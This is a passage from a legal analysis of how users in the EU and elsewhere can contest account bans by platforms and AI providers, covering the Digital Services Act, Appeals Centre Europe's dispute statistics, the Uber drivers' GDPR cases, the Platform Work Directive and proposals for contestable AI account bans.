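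If ChatGPT is a host, she has a right to reasons but no statutory right to an internal appeal. OpenAI must tell her which remedies exist, and its European terms let her appeal, but they do not guarantee her six months to do so, a reasoned reply or supervision by qualified staff. A person who publishes a bombing scene online therefore has better protection than one who shows it only to ChatGPT, although both may lose their accounts and years of work. The rule makes more sense for social networks, where a ban also stops someone from speaking in public.

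If ChatGPT is not a host, a banned user could still argue that OpenAI must act proportionately, because the ban also cuts her off from a search engine and Article 14 covers search engines. OpenAI could reply that it banned her over a chat, not a search. The Act does not address this directly, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

### A ban over payment or location

If OpenAI suspends the translator because her card was declined, or because she seems to be logging in from an unsupported country, Articles 17 and 20 probably don't help her. Both apply when the provider objects to information that the user provided, not to a missing payment or her location. Article 17 says that reasons are due by the date of the restriction "regardless of why or how it was imposed", but that phrase is about timing and doesn't remove this condition. Article 14's duty of proportionality has a similar limit.

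The wording of Article 17 may, however, be broad enough to include someone who enters a false country or another person's card number, since that person has provided information that breaks the terms. But the rest of the article concerns content that a provider might remove, demote or find illegal, which suggests that the legislators weren't thinking of billing records. Courts have yet to decide what the wording covers.

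This gap does little harm when an ordinary payment fails. OpenAI's European terms let it downgrade or suspend the account until it receives the money, and the user can see what to fix. The gap matters much more when the record is wrong, as it may have been when OpenAI accused a ChatGPT subscriber of filing a payment dispute that he said he never filed. A European in his position would have to rely on OpenAI's promise to act reasonably and objectively, on consumer law, or on data protection law.

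A provider can also have several reasons for the same ban, and the one it states may determine the user's rights. The Russian citizen in New Zealand who lost access to Claude after uploading his passport never learned whether the problem was his conversations, his employer or his location. A Russian living in Spain who was banned in the same way could argue that Article 17 entitles him to the facts behind the ban if Anthropic told him that his prompts had broken its usage policy. He probably couldn't if the stated reason was that he appeared to be in Russia, even though that mistake would be the easiest for him to disprove.

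## Appeals Centre Europe and the limits of outside review

When users appeal to an online platform, the company reviews its own decision. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act also lets people in the EU take the dispute to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that reviews platforms' decisions without a lawsuit. They don't have to appeal to the platform first, so they can still ask for an outside review if the platform's appeal button doesn't work. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of these bodies. Its figures show that a reviewer can do little about a ban when the platform doesn't share the evidence.

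### How Article 21 works

A national regulator certifies each body after checking that it is independent, has the right expertise and follows fair, public rules. Coimisiún na Meán certified the Centre on 26 September 2024, according to its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025). The Star's *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum* (2024) reports that the Centre started with €15 million from Meta's Oversight Board. This funding is a reason to watch for favouritism towards Meta, but the Centre has since publicly criticised Meta for withholding evidence.

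Platforms pay for the reviews, even the ones they win. At its launch, the Centre charged platforms €95 a case and users €5, which it refunded if the user won. It has since dropped the user fee. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith. The Centre has 90 days to decide a case, or 180 if the case is highly complex.

The platform must "engage in good faith" with the body, but the decision binds neither side, and a user who loses can still sue. Binding decisions would help users more, but platforms would have a strong complaint about them, because the user alone chooses the body and the platform has to pay it. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded #8* (2025) that it is largely unclear what good faith requires of platforms.

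### From complaint to decision

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes a TikTok user in the Netherlands who disputed a suspension for breaking the rules on violence. Users submit such disputes through a short online form, and the Centre then checks that they are eligible. The Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and accepts disputes about suspensions from the previous six months.

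Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. These exclusions shut out some of the people with the most to lose, including Europeans whom Meta wrongly accused of sharing child abuse material and those who lost an account because of what a hacker did with it.

If the dispute is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the post behind the suspension. TikTok sent the Dutch user's post, which praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The Centre's reviewers check whether a post broke the platform's rules, taking human rights into account, but do not decide whether it was legal. They agreed with TikTok that the Dutch user's post incited violence. In another case, they found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike (a recorded violation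 that counts towards a ban). TikTok told the Centre it had done so.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which rules for the user because the evidence is missing, without judging the merits. Without this rule, a platform could defeat any complaint by ignoring it. A court can also rule against a party that doesn't turn up, but the Centre can't enforce its decisions as a court can. It can only send them to the platform, so a user may win and still be locked out of her account.

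### What the 59% figure covers

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March 2026 it had decided more than 10,200, after an average of 65 days. It upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases, overturned it after a review in 1,714, and issued 7,378 default decisions.

The Centre's headline figure is that it disagreed with platforms 59% of the time. That is 1,714 out of the 2,907 cases in which it saw the content. If it had counted default decisions as victories, the figure would be 88%, but most of those victories would show only that a platform hadn't answered. Leaving them out is the right choice. The 59% still says little about bans, because most of the reviewed cases concerned something else:

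| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | More than 5,000 | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| To get a post back | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To have a harmful post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

(The number of default decisions on accounts is an estimate, obtained by subtracting the other two types from the total.)

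Roughly three-quarters of the reviewed cases came from people who thought a platform had been too lenient. The Centre could review so many of these because the post was usually still online, so it could follow the user's link if the platform sent nothing. It can't do this when an account is suspended, because the link no longer works.

### Suspended accounts

The Centre began accepting suspension disputes across all its platforms in June 2025, and these soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, and it reviewed the evidence in under 3% of the eligible ones. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases, or about 2%. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline says the BBC asked Meta for comment, but it includes no reply from the company.

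The 35% overturn rate for reviewed suspensions can't be applied to the other 5,000 suspensions. Platforms chose which cases to send evidence for, and they may have picked those where they were confident of being right, or those that were easiest to find, such as bans over a single shocking post. Either choice would make their bans look more accurate than they are.

Even if platforms cooperated fully with the Centre's requests, its reviewers could miss mistaken bans, because the Centre asks for only one post and many bans result from several. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from ten certified bodies including the Centre, gives the example of a platform that may ban a user after five strikes, each expiring after 90 days. Suppose a user gets strikes on 1 January, 20 January, 10 February, 1 March and 25 March.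 Although the last post was harassment, the February strike was a mistake. She should have four strikes and a working account, but a reviewer who sees only the last post will uphold the ban.

The dates also matter, because if the last strike had come on 5 April, the January one would already have expired and the ban would be wrong even if all five posts broke the rules. The network therefore wants platforms to send every post that led to a strike, with the date, the rule applied, and whether the ban is based on one violation or several.

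In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, the Centre says it asks for the last post that was subject to a moderation decision within the Centre's scope. If a platform punished someone for a nude photo in March and banned the account for impersonation in April, the Centre might receive the photo, which had nothing to do with the ban.

Sometimes a suspended account contains no offending post. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin who lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-rental project because they were linked to his suspended Facebook account. Reading his last Instagram post would therefore not help a reviewer judge the decision. Meta's email gave no specific reason for the Facebook suspension. When he clicked the link to object, Meta told him it was reviewing his documents,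 although he hadn't sent any.

### Evidence about behaviour and private chats

In many AI bans, as in his, the company objects to a connection or a pattern of use. One example is the ChatGPT subscriber whom OpenAI accused of being linked to a closed account. A reviewer would need to know which account that was, why OpenAI had closed it, what connected the two, and how many innocent people might share the connection. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence than a shared network address at a university.

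An outside reviewer could reduce the conflict between explaining a ban and protecting the detection method, since OpenAI could show the reviewer evidence it withholds from the user. But the user still has to be able to respond to the case against them, and a fraudster would learn something from any question the reviewer asked about the link.

Reviewing a ban over a private chat requires different records. For the translator whose thriller looked like a bomb plot, the reviewer would need the flagged passage, the rule OpenAI applied, and enough of the surrounding conversation to show that the passage was fiction. Seeing one message out of context could mislead the reviewer more than seeing none. The record should also distinguish what she typed from what ChatGPT wrote or an agent opened by itself.

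Getting those records raises a privacy problem that is mostly absent with public posts. The translator can agree to share her conversation, but it may include a client's unpublished manuscript, and another user's may include a friend's medical history. A reviewer should start with the flagged conversation and ask for others only if the ban depended on them.

### The platforms' objections

Platforms often reply that Article 21 doesn't apply. That article covers decisions about information users provide, and some platforms say they banned the user for "behaviour" instead. The ODS Network says this argument has excluded thousands of cases, and answers that a ban after repeated strikes is a direct result of what someone posted, whatever the platform calls the pattern. That seems right, and a platform that disagrees should at least identify the behaviour. One template reply the network quotes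 mentions "account integrity and authenticity policies" without naming a post, a specific rule or any evidence.

The network accepts, however, that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for logging in from a blocked device, using several accounts to inflate engagement without posting anything forbidden, or using tools that get around a platform's security. Bans on AI users for linked accounts or suspicious logins could easily be excluded too, even on a service that Article 21 covers.

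Some platforms also refuse to discuss a temporary restriction once it has ended. In the network's example, a platform removed a post about a candidate on 26 November and restored it on 3 December, two days after the election. The network argues that the decision itself gives the user a right to a review, even after the restriction has ended. It adds that a strike can outlast the restriction. Without a review, the user might also avoid writing anything similar in future.

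Other disputes concern whether the user was in the EU. The network quotes a platform that relied on "account-level country signals" without saying what they showed in that case. A platform may have good reason to reject a complaint from outside the EU, but a person can live in Switzerland and work in France, so the country where she opened her account doesn't establish whether she was in the EU.

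Platforms also say they can't find the content. The Centre replies that its users have already supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed would be enough. The network points out that users can pass on only what the platform gave them, and that a suspended user may no longer be able to look anything up. Including a case number in every suspension notice would solve much of this. The platforms' trade group, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, has drafted a proposal for such a number.

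Privacy is a more serious objection. YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The network replies that EU data protection law already permits the sharing because platforms have a legal duty to cooperate. It adds that bodies should request as little personal data as possible. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre and sent its first posts, so at least part of the problem was solvable.

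The last major objection is cost. Freshfields expects platforms to challenge invoices, possibly in court, because nobody has settled what a reasonable fee is and some bodies seem focused on profit. The bodies also have a conflict of interest, since users choose the body and might prefer one known for ruling in their favour. The network replies that regulators check the fees, which may not exceed the body's costs. Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* also state that its reviewers' pay doesn't depend on the outcome.

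The network insists that platforms pay for default decisions too. At the Centre's launch price, 7,378 of them would cost about €700,000, a trivial sum for companies of this size. Ignoring the requests may well be cheaper than employing people to answer them.

### User Rights and other bodies

User Rights, a body in Berlin that specialises in social media, has had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in making the system look worthwhile, but many of their figures are unflattering.

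In disputes about restricted content that User Rights expected to see, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly all in the user's favour. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. The second figure is higher than the Centre's 59%, but the two bodies handle different mixes of cases, so the gap doesn't show that User Rights is more generous.

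User Rights also tracks what happens afterwards, which the Centre mostly can't do. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and under 7% against Meta's platforms. Differences in the merits of the complaints could explain some of the gap between platforms, but surely not all of it.

Some users win before any ruling, because User Rights forwards the complaint to the platform, which may reverse its decision. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, though in only about 2% at one platform. At the Central European Appeals Hub, a Slovak body, it happened in 16 of 165 cases. An early reversal is probably the best outcome available to a banned user, because it is quick and the platform has already agreed to it.

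No certified body appears to have ruled on a ban from ChatGPT or Claude. The ODS Network's position paper deals with posts, comments, videos and advertisements, not private chats. A user may choose any certified body with the right expertise, so one of those bodies could decide to accept disputes about public GPTs. OpenAI would not have to take part if a body accepted a dispute about an ordinary chat, because Article 21 doesn't cover ordinary chats.

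### Compliance and common standards

The Centre doesn't know how often platforms follow its decisions, because they don't consistently tell it. It can point to individual successes, such as a Czech photographer's artistic nude that Meta restored in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained. But of its more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that monitor hate speech, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

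The ODS Network argues that good faith should require a platform to say whether it will comply with a decision, and to comply unless it has a compelling reason specific to the case, such as a clear error. Disagreeing with the decision would not be enough. This would make decisions nearly binding, which is hard to justify under a law that makes them non-binding. A duty to reply with reasons is much easier to justify, and the replies would also help users judge whether a lawsuit might be worthwhile.

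The network has asked regulators to confirm both duties as part of talks on best practices between platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission. Other proposals include standard packages of evidence for each type of dispute and a rule that platforms keep the records behind a permanent ban for at least 360 days. The network also wants platforms to tell users that outside review exists. After one temporary suspension, a platform told the user only about its customer support.

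The talks do not appear to have produced a final text. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out. Ströbele Romero (2026) explains in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that they cover the reporting of content and Meta's internal appeals, where users will be able to attach up to three files. The commitments do not address the evidence that Meta withholds from outside bodies, and the Commission has no open proceedings about Meta's complaint procedures.

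## Uber drivers' court victory and the EU rules on suspending platform workers

A dispute settlement body can ask Meta for the evidence behind a ban but, unlike a court, can't punish Meta for sending nothing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain why it had closed several drivers' accounts, and in October a lower court imposed heavy penalties because Uber had not done so properly. The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also protects people who use AI services.

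### Three drivers win and one loses

Uber sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports that three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers argued that Uber had broken Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects.

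Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to find possible fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Two employees on its risk team then had to examine the other facts and confirm or rule out fraud. The first court to hear the case accepted this in 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation that both employees had to agree.

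The Court of Appeal was not convinced, because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted three of the drivers. Uber's reviewers worked in Kraków, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are". The court concluded that the employees' part in the decision was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, adds that Uber's privacy statement described deactivation for fraud as an automated decision.

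The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, and the court found that this made real human involvement plausible enough.

Uber said that it did have meaningful human review and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers, whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The court held that Uber had failed to show that its check by two employees was real, but it did not hold that such checks are always worthless. The ruling was about how Uber made its decisions, not whether the drivers had cheated.

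### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam ruling suggests some practical questions to ask about any ban:

- What did the reviewer look at besides the software's flag?
- Did the reviewer know enough to judge it, and have the power to overrule it?
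- Did anyone hear from the user before deciding?
- Can the company show how the reviewer affected the result?

OpenAI told Madbaron, the American in the Baltics who lost an account in June 2026, that a specialised team had manually reviewed the case. Uber made a similar claim about its risk team and lost its case. If Madbaron sued under Article 22, OpenAI would probably have to show what its team had examined. It might well be able to do so, since even a quick review can be thorough when the evidence is a batch of phishing messages.

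The interview is the least reliable of these signs. An employee could phone every driver, read out the accusation and close the account whatever the driver said. Even an employee who listens may defer to the system because of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can follow the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, and make its staff aware of this bias, and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act's rules concern how companies design and organise oversight, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what happened in the particular case.

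### What Uber had to disclose

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors its system had considered and roughly how much weight it had given each. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. According to Metikoš (*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023), the court rejected the objection because Uber wanted to withhold everything, when a partial explanation would have protected its secrets. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that refuses to give even the date of a flagged conversation.

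ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union that supported the drivers, says that Uber then supplied more information only about its human review. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had still not complied with the order with respect to two of the drivers. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, and the court refused to cap it. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court considered the explanation to a third driver sufficient, so Uber was evidently able to explain at least one of its decisions.

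BDK Advokati and ADCU both describe an order to explain the decisions, not to reopen the accounts. In another case, in April 2021, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to restore several drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber did not appear in court to defend that case, so the judgment resembles a default decision from Appeals Centre Europe and shows little about how a contested claim would end.

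Metikoš criticises the Court of Appeal for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted that right in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds a competent reviewer no longer has to explain its software's logic, even if the software selected whom to investigate and supplied most of the evidence.

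### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority treated even temporary suspensions for suspected fraud as solely automated decisions. No person had taken part in them, and drivers could not earn anything while their accounts were blocked.

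Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, but the authority disputes the claim about deactivations for drivers with low ratings. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes fraud suspensions and covers a single year, so it doesn't show how many people the case affected.

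The fine could matter to banned AI users because it treats a suspension as serious even if the company later lifts it. But the decision came six years after a French human rights group filed the original complaint for more than 170 drivers in 2020. The fine also doesn't go to the drivers. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Access, portability and automated decisions

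*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a general guide to the law, predicted that companies and courts would make little use of Article 22, because an earlier EU rule on automated decisions had remained a "dead letter". The Uber cases make that prediction look too pessimistic, at least for workers backed by a union. Two other GDPR rights are easier to use because they don't depend on how the company made its decision.

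| Right | What a person can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of their personal data; for solely automated decisions, also meaningful information about the logic and consequences | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Portability (Article 20) | The personal data they provided, in a format that another service's software can read | Applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and must not harm other people's rights |
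| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Freedom from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent |

A company normally has one month to answer a request under any of these articles, and can take two more if the request is complex. It can't usually charge for the answer.

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent can automate its first decision, but it must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. In the guide's example, an insurer's customer can phone and ask an employee to reconsider.

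The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the article arguably does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan because software recommended it. The EU Court of Justice has since narrowed that loophole.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

SCHUFA is a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it told her only in general terms. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to lend. According to Biber, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had reasoned in an earlier opinion that the applicant would have a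 gap in her protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision.

This could matter for AI accounts when one company checks users and another bans them. If Anthropic banned everyone whom its identity-check company, Persona, rejected, a user could argue that the rejection was the real decision, even if an Anthropic employee formally approved the ban. No court appears to have considered such a case, and Anthropic may well weigh other evidence besides Persona's result.

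In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the assessor must explain, in terms she can understand, how it actually used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

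The Court also ruled that a company wanting to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An AI provider could protect its detection methods in the same way.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The safeguards, including the right to reach a human, would remain. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both approve the change, and either can amend it. Britain, where most of the Uber drivers worked, loosened its own version of the rule in 2025, so companies there can now automate most such decisions if they provide similar safeguards.

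### What the EU now requires for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) gives people who work through apps clearer protection than the GDPR does. Its rules on automated decisions generally apply to self-employed people as well as employees. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, in jobs that now include care work and translation.

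Under Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The GDPR's contract and consent exceptions do not apply, and workers do not have to prove that losing the account affected them significantly. The people who oversee the software need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform must protect them from dismissal for doing so. Uber's reviewers would have been more convincing witnesses if the court had known they could safely disagree with the software.

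Article 11 covers what happens next:

1. The platform gives written reasons, at the latest on the day a restriction, suspension or termination takes effect.
2. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person and ask for a review.
3. The platform replies in writing within two weeks of the request, with a precise and properly supported answer.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform corrects it within two weeks. If it can't, it offers adequate compensation.

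The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions in future and, if necessary, change the software or stop using it. This duty would apply if a fault like OpenAI's in June 2026 affected workers on a delivery app.

The two-week limit for a reply is much better than no limit, but a courier without savings may still miss a rent payment while waiting. The directive requires a human decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who decides will be any more careful than Uber's staff in Kraków. Courts will have to decide whether approving 200 suspensions an hour meets that requirement.

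Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four of the 27 did so. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, which appears with those three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

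The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law contains the same right. In countries without such a law yet, courts must still interpret existing laws in line with the directive as far as they can, and governments that remain late risk fines. Couriers there can also still use the GDPR.

### Seattle's ordinance

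Seattle passed a similar law in 2023 for delivery workers and some other app workers, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. A company must normally give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating an account, have a person review the decision, and supply the records it was based on. Workers have 90 days to challenge a deactivation, and the company must answer within 14 days.

Seattle's two-week notice period is the biggest difference from the EU directive, which lets a platform give its reasons on the day it closes the account. The notice gives a courier time to correct a mistake before losing any income. A thief or a violent worker could do more harm in those two weeks, so Seattle allows immediate deactivation for egregious misconduct. Advance notice would also make sense for an AI account that breached a subscription rule, but not for one sending phishing messages.

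Uber and Instacart sued, arguing among other things that requiring a fair written deactivation policy violated their freedom of speech. Federal courts declined to block the ordinance while the case continued. That was an important early win for the city, but it doesn't show whether more workers are getting their accounts back. It is too early to judge the law by its results, because the city phased in enforcement and gave its labour office full powers only from June 2027.

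### Can a banned AI customer use these rights?

Suppose again that the translator whose thriller looked like a bomb plot lives in Germany, and that OpenAI has suspended her account. Her safest first step is an access request. She can ask for the flagged conversation, the classifier's label, and any notes staff made about her during the appeal. She doesn't need to show that the ban was automated, because Article 15 covers personal data however the company uses it. She doesn't need a working account either. OpenAI must still answer her request if she can't use its portal because her account is deactivated, as happened to one ChatGPT subscriber in June 2026.

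OpenAI accused the subscriber of being linked to a closed account. A European in his position could also use the right of access to his personal data to ask what connected the two accounts. But if the closed account belonged to a stranger, OpenAI might have to withhold that person's details, including the ones he needed to explain the link.

Article 20 lets the translator ask for the text she pasted into ChatGPT in a form she can move to Claude or Gemini. OpenAI might object that a novel about invented people is not personal data about her, or that she did not provide ChatGPT's rewritten version. Her prompts are connected to her account, which weakens the first objection. The second is stronger, though Article 15 may still give her a copy of replies that contain information about her. Neither article has a general exception for people who broke a company's rules, so a provider could find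 it difficult to withhold a European user's whole history because of one flagged conversation.

Article 22 is harder to invoke because she can't know at first whether her ban was solely automated. OpenAI's policy doesn't require staff to review flagged content. OpenAI would have the records, and after the Uber ruling a court would probably expect the company to produce them.

She would also have to show that the effect on her was serious enough. If OpenAI terminates her account, she can argue that this ends her contract, which the Amsterdam court treated as a legal effect in the drivers' case. A suspension leaves the contract in place, so she would have to argue that its effect on her is "similarly significant". The EU's data protection authorities advise considering whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes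 them from something.

OpenAI's best reply would be that an Uber driver without the app can't drive for Uber at all, while the translator can still translate and could subscribe to Claude within minutes. To rebut this, she would need evidence such as the contract she lost, a terminology list stored only in ChatGPT, or a client who required her to use it. Several smaller losses might also be significant together. In one of the linked Amsterdam cases, the court found Uber's pricing system significant because it affected every fare a driver earned. A claim by a free user who lost access for an hour would almost certainly fail.

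Even if she succeeds on both points, OpenAI could argue that automated suspensions are necessary for its contract with her, because no staff could check every message in time to stop abuse. That argument is much more plausible for a short block than for a permanent closure. If OpenAI relied on this exception in either case, it would have to let her reach a person and contest the decision. This right may be the most useful part of Article 22 for her, because the Digital Services Act doesn't entitle her to a staff-supervised appeal over a private chat.

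If OpenAI refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or sue, and she can seek compensation for losses caused by a GDPR breach. But the Uber drivers spent years on their cases, with a union's help, and that is a lot to expect of someone with a $20 subscription.

The Platform Work Directive does not help her against OpenAI, even though she needs ChatGPT for her job. It covers companies that organise people's paid work, and OpenAI sells her a tool. The directive would protect her if she found clients through a translation app that assigned jobs by algorithm. Suppose she lived in Italy and both companies suspended her over the same chapter. The translation app would have to have a human make the decision, give her written reasons that day and reply to her challenge within two weeks. The directive would not require OpenAI to do any of this, although she might lose more work from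 losing ChatGPT.

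## Proposals for making AI account bans contestable

Under several proposals, people who lose an AI account would get protection similar to what the Platform Work Directive gives couriers. The proposals aim for contestability, meaning that someone affected by a decision can challenge it and get it changed.

### Four proposals

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary code that human rights groups and academics wrote for internet companies in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Under the code, a company that suspends an account should send the user a notice that they can read without the account. The notice should identify the content at issue, the clause it broke and how the company detected it. A person who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, consider any new information and explain the result. Twelve large companies have endorsed the code, including Google and Meta, but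 Meta still gave Jasmine Ault no specific reason for her ban.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a legal right instead, modelled on due process. They also set out the main choices in designing one, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. Legislators can write a rule, which fixes details such as deadlines in advance, or a standard, which says only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to companies, regulators or courts. Either can deal with procedure alone or also state the grounds on which a user should win. Applied to AI bans, the four combinations might look like this:

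| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The provider must answer an appeal within 14 days | The provider must answer within 14 days, and restore the account unless it shows that the user broke a published rule |
| Standard | Users may contest a ban | Users may contest a ban that is disproportionate |

A standard with no detailed requirements can adapt to new products, but a provider could claim to meet it with a form and a template refusal. A deadline is easy to check, but a provider can meet it by quickly refusing every appeal. The rule that sets grounds for winning an appeal would help the translator most, because OpenAI would have to prove that she broke a rule. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also puts the burden of proof on the company that runs the system. Some users who did break the rules would get their accounts back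 because the evidence against them was weak, so legislators would have to decide how strong the proof must be.

Abiri also wants short, published deadlines, and says a company's silence should not count as a refusal. Under the proposal, successful appeals would make up for the user's loss where appropriate, and a public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. Abiri worries that companies will stage appeals that look impressive but change nothing, and so proposes that reviewers have a guaranteed right to see the records and that the provider not choose which cases reviewers hear.

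No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, is the only one of the four specifically about AI accounts. It demands clear reasons for bans, real human review, warnings when appropriate, access to data after a lockout, and "a meaningful path back". The campaign began with a family grievance. One of its members, Amy, says Anthropic banned her father, who lives in California and paid for Claude Max. He appealed, sent several follow-up emails over three or four weeks, and never heard from a person. Anthropic finally refused to reinstate him "due to a violation of our Usage Policy" but did not name the violation.

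The campaign does not include Anthropic's side, so readers can't tell from the story whether the ban was right, but it does show how little a user may learn from losing an appeal. The demand for a way to regain access needs more detail, because a process that is fair to someone who misunderstood a subscription rule would be far too lenient for someone who used Claude to write ransomware.

### Reasons and evidence

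A reason doesn't help much if the user can't check it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) studied 168 legal disputes over decisions that algorithms made or influenced. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about how the system treated them won 101 of 109, while people without such evidence won one of 11. Stewart accepts that this doesn't prove that evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, and judges may grant access to evidence more readily when a claim already looks strong. Still, the translator needs to see the flagged passage to check the reason for the ban.

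Stewart proposes letting people test the classifier used to judge them. The translator could resubmit her chapter with a sentence explaining that it comes from a novel. If the label then changed from "planning violence" to "fiction", she would have good evidence for her appeal. Each person would get up to 50 tests.

This would also help offenders. An operator with 1,000 banned accounts would get 50,000 tests, probably enough to learn a lot about what the classifier misses. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests in fraud cases, and would limit or supervise access in content moderation. For AI bans, having the provider's reviewers run the tests during the appeal would be simpler, because they could do it without showing the user any scores.

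Sometimes the law forbids an explanation. A court may order a company not to tell a user about an investigation, and in Britain a bank employee can commit a crime by telling a customer that the bank has reported him for suspected money laundering. Even "we can't tell you why" may reveal the investigation if every other banned user gets a reason. This problem has no complete solution, but a provider could set a date to reconsider the case and send the user the reasons once the law allows it.

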